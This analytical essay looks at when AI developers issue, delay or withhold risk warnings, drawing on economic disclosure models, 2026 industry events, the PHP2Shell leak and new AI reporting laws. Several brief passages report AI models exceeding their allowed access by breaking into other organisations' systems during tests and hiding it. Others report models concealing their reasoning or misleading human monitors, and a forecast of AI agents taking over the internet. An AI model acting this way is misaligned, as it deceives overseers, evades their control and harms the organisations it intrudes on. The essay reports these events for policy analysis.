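These figures assume that everyone speaks as soon as they can, but a sender with an unsound warning may prefer to wait. In an example with 100 senders of sound warnings and 100 of unsound ones, half of each group get their information three months before the deadline and the rest a week before. Each sender's payoff is the receiver's final belief that the warning is sound, which is zero if investigators expose it. An unsound sender who warns early has a 40% chance of escaping exposure, in which case the receiver's belief is 71%, so the expected payoff is 29%. For one who waits, the chance is 90% and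 the belief is 53%, so the expected payoff is 47% and waiting looks better.

But if all 50 of the unsound senders who could warn early waited instead, every early warning would be sound and the receiver would trust it completely. One of the 50 could then expect 40% by warning early, compared with 32% by waiting. The two choices are equally good when about 15 of them warn early and 35 wait. The table shows the probability that a warning is sound if nobody has exposed it.

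| | Released three months before | Released a week before |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone warns at once | 71% | 53% |
| Unsound senders choose their date | 89% | 40% |

A late warning is therefore weaker evidence than an early one, but a receiver who dismissed every surviving late warning would be wrong 40% of the time, because some honest senders only learn of the risk at the last minute. If investigators could expose 40% of unsound warnings within a week, fewer senders of unsound warnings would wait, and a warning that survived the week would have a 54% chance of being sound. A government laboratory that can test a claimed capability in days thus makes honest last-minute warnings more believable.

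The general model gives the same pattern. In the equilibrium Gratton and colleagues focus on, senders with sound information release it immediately, while senders with unsound information release it later on average and sometimes never. They can stay silent without revealing that their information is unsound, because the receiver doesn't know whether they had any to release. They also wait longer if the receiver already thinks well of senders, since exposure would then do them more harm.

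*When to Drop a Bombshell*, a 2016 draft by Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, gives a real example of the risk of releasing information early. On September 8, 2004, less than two months before the US presidential election, CBS broadcast a story about George W. Bush's military service that relied on four documents. On September 20, the network reported that its source had lied. The source could have waited until the last days of the campaign, too late for anyone to check the documents, but voters might then have dismissed the story as a dirty trick.

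### Evidence from scandals and share listings

To test the model, Gratton and colleagues looked at 15 scandals from the first terms of five American presidents between 1977 and 2008. They called a scandal real if later evidence proved wrongdoing or other damaging conduct, and fake if a libel case succeeded or everyone involved was cleared. Most of the fake scandals appeared in the three months before the election, while the real ones were spread across the term.

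The statistics are fragile because there are so few cases. Over the full terms, the probability of a difference in timing at least this large arising by chance was 11.4%, which would not normally count as significant. In the last 60 weeks before the election it was 0.3%, but that result is based on ten scandals. The researchers also decided for themselves which scandals were fake.

Gratton and colleagues also tested the model on a far larger set of cases, American stock market listings from 1983 to 2016. A company that goes public chooses how long investors have to study it between the announcement and the first day of trading. If the model is right, companies that know their prospects are poor should leave less time. The researchers divided the listings into those that later did better than the market and those that did worse, using 529 listings with three years of results and 403 with five.

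If timing had been identical, the chance of seeing such a difference would have been 0.1% or less in both groups. The five-year results also fitted the exact order that the model predicts, but the three-year results did not, and a second test decisively rejected that order. The data also cannot show that weak companies hurried on purpose, because they may have needed money sooner. The listings support the idea that short notice is a bad sign, but they are much weaker evidence for why.

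The main difficulty with AI warnings is that investigation may be unable to test them. Unlike a claim about hacking, a claim that AI may escape human control some years from now is no more likely to be disproved in three months of investigation than in one week. If the probability of exposure is close to zero in both cases, the formula gives about 50% for both, and the receiver learns nothing from the date of the warning.

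### How bad news sets off more bad news

*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2010) shows how several companies can announce bad news in the same week without coordinating. In the paper's model, a manager may or may not know something about the firm, and investors cannot tell which. The manager cannot lie but can stay silent, and so speaks only when the truth would make the firm look better than silence would.

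Suppose the public rates a developer's safety at 80 out of 100 as long as it announces nothing. The developer knows of an embarrassing incident that would lower the rating to 65, so it keeps quiet. Then a rival admits to a serious breach, and the public lowers its rating of every silent developer to 55. Admitting the smaller incident would now raise the developer's rating from 55 to 65. Good news from outside makes companies slower to disclose incidents.

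The result depends on the company having had a chance to speak first. If bad outside news arrives before the company knows anything, it lowers the standard the company's own information has to meet to be worth disclosing, but also makes that information likely to be worse, and in the model these effects cancel exactly. When companies could have spoken earlier, most of those with good information have already done so, and those still silent disproportionately have bad information.

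Acharya and colleagues also predict that a company that knows when outside news is due will hold back its own news just beforehand, in case the outside news is good. They expect no such blackout if nobody can predict the date. As evidence of clustering, they cite a 2007 study by Tse and Tucker, which found that profit warnings within an industry, unlike good news, came in clusters. The warnings also came sooner when the market was doing badly.

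In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. Days later, also in July, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had broken into three organisations' systems after a configuration error gave them internet access during tests, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later described incidents at other companies, including his own, as similar to OpenAI's but less severe.

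The model predicts this order, with the smaller admission after the larger one. But OpenAI's news could also have led Anthropic to search its own records, in which case Anthropic had nothing to admit before that search. The date Anthropic's staff first learned of the break-ins would show which explanation is right.

### June 2026: warnings and share filings

The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that Anthropic submitted the confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1. That same week it published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" in developing the most advanced models. The paper argued that AI was approaching recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors and humans lose meaningful oversight.

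OpenAI made its own confidential filing on June 8. The same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation with the power to slow development. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on June 9. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on June 10, Amodei contrasted the speed of AI with the slowness of political institutions and called for binding regulation.

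The Next Web accepts that the companies may be sincere, but suggests that the papers could also be insurance, because they cost nothing to publish and let the companies claim later that they had warned everyone. Either way, the companies may not have timed the warnings to fit the share sales.

Companies make so many announcements that a warning will often fall near one by chance. Suppose two developers together have 24 launches, funding rounds and filings a year, on random dates. A warning published on a random day then has a 63% chance of falling within a week of at least one of them. A share filing is much rarer, so a given warning has only a 4% chance of falling within a week of it. But if a company issues a dozen warnings a year, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fall within a week of the filing.

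By this measure, Anthropic's paper, published in the week of its filing, is weak evidence of planning. OpenAI's plan, published on the day of its filing, is stronger evidence, because the chance that one of a dozen warnings would fall on a filing day is about 3%. The coincidence is less surprising than that figure suggests, because people noticed it for being striking. Still, someone at OpenAI probably chose the two dates together. A company about to seek public investors has an ordinary reason to explain its intentions, and a warning can be sincere even if its date was planned.

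Fast AI progress could also explain much of the sequence of share sales and warnings. Anthropic disclosed in its paper that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's own software. This figure would impress an investor and is also a reason to worry about recursive self-improvement. If progress was unusually fast that spring, we would expect both share sales and warnings, even if a company's finance and policy staff did not coordinate.

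The bombshell model gives little support to the marketing explanation. Anthropic's shares did not begin trading until November, about five months after these warnings. Under the model, a company using an unsound warning to lift its share price should have waited until closer to the sale. But five months of scrutiny probably could not have exposed a false prediction about self-improvement, so Anthropic deserves only a little credit for warning early.

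### September 2026: a resignation and an essay

The September sequence began when Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. The main events were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 8 | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| September 9 | Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, publicly agrees with him about the danger |
| September 10 | Anthropic publishes a report on misuse of its models |
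| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk agree |
| September 20 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| September 29 | AI companies sign a White House accord on safety |

Some accounts date the resignation to September 9, and both dates can be correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the resignation and Hubinger's reply just after midnight in California on the 9th, which was morning in Europe. Anthropic released a new Opus model in September.

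People quickly suspected a campaign. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon on the day he resigned, so he must have arranged at least the interview in advance. Five days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* (2026) reports that some users of X suspected a publicity drive tied to the push for regulation, but that no independent evidence showed that political groups or funders had organised it. Someone acting alone who wanted to be heard would probably also have arranged an interview for that day.

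*From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) mentions that another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, quit about a week before Coxon and complained that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". The two men may have coordinated, or they may have seen the same events and reached the same conclusion.

Anthropic cannot have compiled its misuse report in response to Coxon's resignation, which came only two days before the report was published. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is more than 140 pages long and covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance and attempts at biological misuse. Anthropic published it on Thursday, September 10 (Vicens and Baptista, 2026, *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*).

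Anthropic could, however, have moved its publication by a few days. The previous reports had appeared in March, August and November 2025, so no regular schedule fixed the date. Almost every week has some AI news, so a report ready in early September would have appeared close to some of it on almost any date.

### Was the essay a reply?

Amodei's essay appeared four days after the resignation, and its date is the hardest to explain. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that the 3,800-word essay never mentions Coxon but repeats his diagnosis point by point. The two differ mainly on the remedy. Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, but made any slowdown depend on other companies and governments.

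The disclosure model gives a reason to respond quickly. After Coxon accused the company's leaders of gambling with people's lives and Hubinger agreed that AI might kill everyone, the public could have taken silence from Amodei as indifference. The model fits this case only loosely, because it is about facts that a company can prove, while most of the essay is opinion, and because Amodei had spoken publicly before.

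There is good evidence that the ideas predated the resignation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months". He gave two reasons, the acceleration of AI research since about the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. He linked to the evaluator METR's investigation of the attack, dated August 26. His title came from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow the most advanced AI research.

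The signatories of that statement coordinated it openly. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and Pachocki among them and reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. The statement also followed bad news from outside, appearing days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*.

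Anthropic also seems to have prepared its offer to outside evaluators in advance. Amodei promised them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. A company would normally need more than four days to agree to this with its lawyers and security staff. Most likely, Amodei had been working towards the essay for some time, and the resignation affected at most when he published it.

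The rivals backed the essay within hours. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI "in recent weeks". If that is true, he could have agreed at once without seeing the essay beforehand. Musk's endorsement was shorter, and he added that he had long been sounding the alarm. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, also backed the essay and linked it to his July proposal for an industry standards body.

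Each of these men had a stake in the matter. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data centre capacity. It also reports that Altman said on the same day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, calling a sale "ill-advised" given the safety concerns. His finance chief had told staff a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027, so Altman may have given up very little by waiting. The decision may therefore support his warning less than it seems to.

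GZERO Media accepted that the executives had some legitimate concern but suggested that they also had a financial motive besides attracting investors, since a slower pace would suit companies that were struggling to finance and build enough data centres. If so, the companies' interest in slowing down should fade once they have the funding and the data centres.

Alberto called the essay's timing "impeccable" in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Coxon had made safety a mainstream subject, the hacking incidents had made it concrete, and two American companies were so far ahead that a slowdown seemed unlikely to give China the lead. All of this is true, but it does not show whether the motive was sincere or cynical, because a sincere person trying to persuade people would have picked the same week. If the essay was meant to win over the US government, it failed at first,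 as President Trump rejected a slowdown almost immediately.

Amodei's most alarming forecast was that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. This forecast also could not be checked before investors bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026. His statements about incidents that had already happened were riskier for him, because METR and the affected companies could contradict them.

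OpenAI's pause began eight days after the essay but probably had a separate cause. The company said it stopped training after a research model gained limited internet access. Whether the warnings influenced the September 29 accord is less clear, because officials may have been negotiating it long before Coxon resigned.

### Telling planning from reaction

The best explanation for the public evidence is that the July attacks and the acceleration of AI research gave many people the same reason to worry, and that once one person had spoken, the others had more reason to speak. The evidence does not rule out private coordination over the dates. The companies' internal records could settle much of this.

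| Record | If the September warnings were planned together | If people reacted to one another |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of Amodei's essay | A version from August with a publication date | A date chosen, or large changes made, after September 8 |
| Messages to Altman and Musk | They had the text before September 12 | They first read it when the public did |
| The misuse report's release date | Moved to fall in the same week | Fixed weeks earlier for ordinary reasons |
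| Coxon's messages before resigning | He discussed the date with Anthropic's leaders or campaigners | He discussed it only with reporters and friends |

Some of these records could support different conclusions. For example, Amodei's essay links to the misuse report, so whoever finished the essay knew about the report. That shows ordinary coordination inside one company, but it is no evidence that Coxon or OpenAI took part.

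If the warnings prove to have been planned together, anyone assessing them should count them as fewer independent judgements, though they could still be true. Altman's endorsement, for example, adds little to the essay's credibility if he saw it in advance, but more if OpenAI had reached the same view on its own evidence.

Companies' actions after a warning are easier to observe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November with principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. This counts against the idea that the September essay was a quick reply to an awkward resignation. It is weaker evidence against a marketing motive, because Anthropic's shares began trading in the same month. If Anthropic is still paying for embedded evaluators in late 2027, and they have published findings that hurt the company,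 the marketing explanation will be much harder to defend.

A larger sample would give better evidence than one week in September about whether developers time their warnings around commercial events. A researcher could list every major warning from the leading developers since 2019, along with every launch, funding round and filing, and count how many warnings fell within a week of one of these events. They could then shift all the warnings by the same random number of days, count again, and repeat this several thousand times. If the real dates produced more matches than nearly all the shifted ones, chance would be a poor explanation for the overlap.

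## Warnings held back, leaked or required by law

A developer that can choose when to issue a warning can also choose never to issue it. How much the public should infer from its silence depends on what people know about the developer and how much hiding a danger would hurt it.

### What silence reveals

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller often cannot hide bad news by keeping quiet. The argument requires that buyers know the seller has the information, that the seller can prove whatever it discloses, and that proving it costs nothing.

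Suppose 60 developers have each tested a model for safety. A third scored 90 out of 100, a third 40 and a third 20. A developer can publish its score or withhold it, but cannot fake it. If all 60 kept quiet, the public would assume that each had the average score of 50. Those with 90 would therefore publish, and the average among the rest would fall to 30. Those with 40 would then publish too, leaving only the developers with 20. The public can infer their score without seeing it, so they gain nothing by hiding it.

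Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails if the public does not know whether the sender has found anything. Suppose only 30 of the 60 developers have run the test, ten with each score, and outsiders cannot tell which ones. The 30 untested models would also score 50 on average. If only the developers that scored 90 publish, the silent group's average is 42, because it includes 30 untested models averaging 50, ten with 40 and ten with 20. A developer that scored 40 now looks better by saying nothing, and one that scored 20 gains even more.

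| Developers that have run the test | Scores they publish | Score the public infers from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 60 | 90 and 40 | 20 |
| 54 of 60 | 90 and 40 | 27.5 |
| 30 of 60 | 90 only | 42 |

Dye's version is closer to the situation in AI, because outsiders seldom know which tests a developer has run on an unreleased model. It also suggests that requiring developers to list their tests, without the results, would make withholding the results look worse and so lead developers to disclose some of them.

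Both versions assume that the public knows which results the sender would like to hide. A model's hacking ability can also attract investors, so a developer's silence about it is harder to interpret than silence about, say, a failed safeguard.

### How lawsuits change what firms disclose

In these examples, the sender faces no penalty for hiding bad news. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) adds the threat of a lawsuit. In its model, a manager watches the firm's value move between high and low. The manager can announce bad news for free but must spend money to prove good news. If the manager hides bad news, outsiders may discover it, and the firm may then have to pay. For example, with a 20% chance of discovery each year and a payment of $50 million, hiding bad news costs the firm an average of $10 million a year.

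Even a large penalty would not make every troubled firm confess. If investors believed it did, they would take silence as good news and bid up the shares of any quiet firm, which would give troubled firms a reason to keep quiet. In equilibrium, troubled firms confess only some of the time, once their share price has fallen to a certain level. Healthy firms spend less on proving that they are healthy, because investors already take silence as a fairly good sign. Under the threat of lawsuits, firms therefore disclose more bad news and less good news.

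Marinovic and Varas conclude that strict liability for withholding information can be a cheap way to inform investors, especially where the details are trade secrets. Such liability could similarly help an honest AI developer reassure people without publishing its model's design.

The model also predicts that if a product has a fixed life, such as a drug under patent, firms tend to delay bad news and release it in a cluster shortly before that life ends. AI models have short commercial lives, so a researcher could check whether developers admit a model's faults mainly when its replacement is ready.

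Whistle-blowers make concealment riskier but cannot end it. If no firm hid anything, nobody would go to the trouble of investigating, and hiding information would become safe again. One of the paper's examples is the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to a $3 billion settlement that covered its withholding of data on the heart risks of a diabetes drug. Four of its employees had tipped off the government.

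A company's report to a regulator can expose what it left out of its public statements. In October 2023 a self-driving car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suggested publicly that the car had stopped on impact, but it also had to report the accident to regulators. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and let the investors' main claims proceed, according to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026). Pao, Brien and Quinn expect new AI laws to create many more such records.

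Pao and colleagues, partners at a law firm, note that courts often treat general statements about safety as harmless boasting. They advise companies to use plain, non-technical language because it is harder to measure against a legal definition. A company that follows this advice will lower its legal risk by giving the public less to check.

### When secrecy protects people

Some delays protect the people a warning is meant for. Attackers can learn where to look from a warning about a software flaw, and users can do little until the developer has written a fix. Security researchers therefore practise coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell those who can fix the flaw and later tell the public, on an agreed schedule. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* explains that companies downstream also get early notice, so they can have protections ready when the fix comes out. The arrangement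 is not legally binding.

Releasing a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, because attackers can compare the new version of the program with the old one. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* reports that they routinely do this within hours of a release. Filters that block attacks across a large network can also reveal a flaw, because anyone can send test requests and see which ones get through.

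The best-known disclosure deadline is 90 days, popularized by Google's Project Zero team. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University uses 45 days. After the deadline, the finder may publish the flaw whether or not a fix exists, so a company can't keep it secret indefinitely. Small projects often have no fixed policy. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) notes that GitHub's advisory form has no field for a disclosure date, so the maintainer and the finder have to agree on one themselves.

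A long deadline is safe only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw on their own. Suppose they have a 0.5% chance of finding it each day, which adds up to 36% over 90 days. If AI tools raise the daily chance to 2%, the 90-day chance rises to 84%, and the deadline would have to fall to about 22 days to bring it back to 36%. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) even calls the usual 90 days pointless now that AI finds flaws so quickly. But maintainers still need time to write a fix that works.

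### The PHP leak of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. Two critical flaws in it, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. The security firm Calif reported an attack on August 11, 2026, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026). Both firms were using AI tools. When two parties find a flaw on the same day, others may well find it soon, so this one was unlikely to stay secret for long.

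The secrecy nearly lasted until October 22, when the PHP project planned to release its fixes. The project had already sent them privately to the makers of Linux systems, among others. The table follows the PHP Foundation's account, as reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) and Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, and adds observations from Fastly and one from Amazon.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
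|---|---|
| October 17 | An Amazon decoy server records an attempt to use the flaws |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread online, with an inflated severity score but no technical details |
| October 20, 19:30 | PHP announces the coming fixes and moves them forward a day |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of a working attack |
| October 21, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
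| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard, a security company with early access, publishes software containing the fix |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes |

The first leak seems to have been an honest mistake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, a consultant who posted the reference numbers on the forum Hacker News later apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo. That contact had heard the same from her own contact.

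Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he decided to release the fix early after talking to several other researchers, gave it to everyone instead of only to customers, and notified the group at once. The PHP Foundation replied that Chainguard had let attackers study the fix while most users could not yet get it. The complaint is fair, but the early release cannot have started the attacks, because Fastly had seen an attack kit more than two hours earlier. Fastly and Akamai, which both criticised companies that moved early, sell security services and gain when a competitor looks reckless.

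Nobody has explained how the attacker behind the October 17 attempt learned of the flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon's researchers did not know. Either someone with early access had disclosed them or the attacker had found them independently. In both cases, the embargo had stopped protecting users before the public leak.

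The official release drew far more attacks than the leak. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. These numbers overstate the danger because they count attempts rather than break-ins, and many of the requests came from people checking their own systems. About a third of the traffic Fastly recorded from tools named after the flaws was labeled defensive by its senders.

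The warnings before the release included steps that administrators could take. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the European Union's cybersecurity team told organisations to prepare to install the fixes. The European team also suggested disconnecting systems that could not be fixed at once. The Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its guidance.

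Three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* found only a handful of confirmed break-ins and quoted experts who thought people had overestimated the threat. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026), the security firm Dream had identified 25 servers compromised in attacks that began on October 23. Some of the servers allegedly belonged to organisations linked to the US government. The threat was therefore real, but the mass break-ins many people feared had not happened.

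Quick repairs can explain only part of this. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) cites an estimate by the internet-scanning company Censys that more than half of over 50 million exposed servers still lacked the fix in mid-November. If repairs had been the main protection, attackers should have broken into many of the unrepaired servers. More likely, the attack was hard to carry out on real servers, as several experts said.

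An embargo did not cause the longest delay. A developer working for the PHP Foundation had noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody had shown how to attack it, and the possible fixes risked breaking other software. The security team never reached a consensus. The foundation, which has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, later called this a "structural failure", according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). After Calif demonstrated an attack, the team needed 71 days to produce a fix, and people worked around the clock on some of those days. A 22-day deadline would have left users with a public flaw and no fix.

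### Findings that come out late

The risk of helping attackers might justify leaving a few details out of a system card, but not publishing the whole card late. OpenAI released its research tool deep research on February 2, 2025, and the system card on February 25. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published the model's first card about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. But in the meantime, people were using the model without being able to read the safety test results.

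A model card might be late because of slow paperwork or because the company wanted to keep bad results out of the launch coverage. If companies are delaying cards to avoid bad publicity, late cards should contain more worrying findings than punctual ones, whereas slow paperwork should produce little difference. A researcher could check this with a few dozen cards.

Outsiders may never see a card for a model that stays inside the company. On November 24, 2026, Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest unreleased models were safe to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* summarises their account that some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and had been difficult or, at times, impossible to control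 during tests. Some of the employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

Neither company denied this in the replies that Axios published. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. The delay is some evidence that the company acts on its worries, but it does not show outsiders what the tests found.

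The report is good evidence of serious concern inside both companies, but it can't reliably show how common that concern is, because its sources were a small fraction of staff and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Anonymous sources also risk less by giving a warning. But the report was not written to launch a product. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial sale price for the first time in early trading that day. The report may not have caused the fall, but a listed company has an obvious reason to keep such findings quiet.

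In Dye's terms, the public learned from the leak that the companies had test results. Silence about these models is therefore more suspicious than it was before the leak, much as the inferred score in the example falls from 42 to 27.5 when people learn that nearly every developer has run the test.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees who break a company's silence take a risk. In September 2026 OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, to unlock their personal phones, and a week later the company fired all three. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Some of them had set their chats with that person to delete automatically.

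OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In its statement, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say what it was. It also said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

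The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak believes the real reason was that he had repeatedly warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its models think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and that he denies sharing company secrets. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed.

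Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. The deleted messages prove little, since people delete messages to protect their privacy as well as to hide leaks. OpenAI may well have had a legitimate secret to protect. Anthropic, which also gives METR's evaluators access, tells its staff not to share model designs with them. But the three researchers had been warning colleagues that new designs could make models harder to understand and control, so the trade secret and the safety concern both involved model designs. A company that punished someone for discussing those designs could silence a safety warning without intending to.

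If OpenAI was protecting its designs, it would probably keep letting assessors in and treat other leaks of designs just as severely. If it was punishing critics, outside access would probably shrink and critics who had shared nothing would lose their jobs too. The early evidence is mixed. OpenAI announced it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, assessed its safety systems from inside the company, but METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

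The dismissals could weaken later warnings whatever the motive was. In the earlier example, the sender warns in 60% of dangerous situations and 20% of harmless ones, so silence lowers the estimated probability of danger from 10% to about 5%. If fear of dismissal cuts employees' warning rates from those levels to 15% and 5%, their silence should lower the estimate only to 9%, which provides little reassurance.

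### Companies that acknowledge no risk

Silence about AI's risks is common well beyond the developers. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 risks from AI. Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. For the 1,000 largest, the estimate is 62%, with a margin of error from 54% to 70%. This implies that about 65% of the companies ranked from 101 to 1,000 acknowledged none.

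By Dye's reasoning, a company's silence does not prove concealment. The company may face little risk from AI, may not have looked, or may have found something and kept it quiet. Saeri and colleagues tried to narrow down these explanations by comparing the documents with the judgements of 272 experts. Companies in more vulnerable industries were more likely to acknowledge a risk, but even in industries that the experts called extremely vulnerable, most companies did not. Developers of general-purpose AI have very likely looked for risks, but while 85% of those in the sample acknowledged discrimination, only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that people did not intend. The sample includes only companies publicly listed in December 2025, so OpenAI and Anthropic are missing.

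Saeri and colleagues favour standard reporting requirements and cite a precedent from climate policy. After Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

### Deadlines set by law

Three laws now set the timing of some warnings from the most advanced AI developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover catastrophic risks from frontier models. The EU AI Act is much broader, but its closest equivalent is a set of duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they are powerful enough to cause large-scale harm.

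| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an incident report | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | A critical safety incident, which the law defines much as California does | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law |
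| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergency | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in an emergency | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
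| Regular risk reports | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Confidential summaries of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | Technical documents for the AI Office on request |
| What becomes public | A safety framework, a report on each new model by its release date, and a yearly anonymised summary of incidents from 2027 | A safety framework and a report on each new model by its release date | No general duty to publish incident reports |
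| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since January 2026 | No, from January 1, 2027 | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

A voluntary EU code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Companies that follow it send a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. From January 2027, a developer covered by both state laws will face a New York deadline twelve days earlier than California's, so New York's rule will probably determine how quickly it reports an incident.

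The American laws address late system cards by requiring developers to publish their report on a new model no later than its release. Pao and colleagues note that a system card can satisfy New York's requirement. The laws do less about unreleased models. California's summaries cover risks from internal use, so the state may already have learned about some of the problems Axios reported, but the public would not have.

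The reporting triggers also leave gaps. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, so under SB 53 the incident would count only if they had deceived OpenAI in a way that made catastrophe materially more likely. The models reportedly tried to hide what they had done, but whether that meets the test is arguable. A developer can also put off the deadline by investigating slowly, since the 15 days begin when it discovers the incident. The PHP flaws would trigger none of these reports because they were faults in ordinary software, even though AI helped to find them.

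SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Korbak's warnings to colleagues might qualify, but his conversations with METR would not, because the law does not cover reports to outside evaluators.

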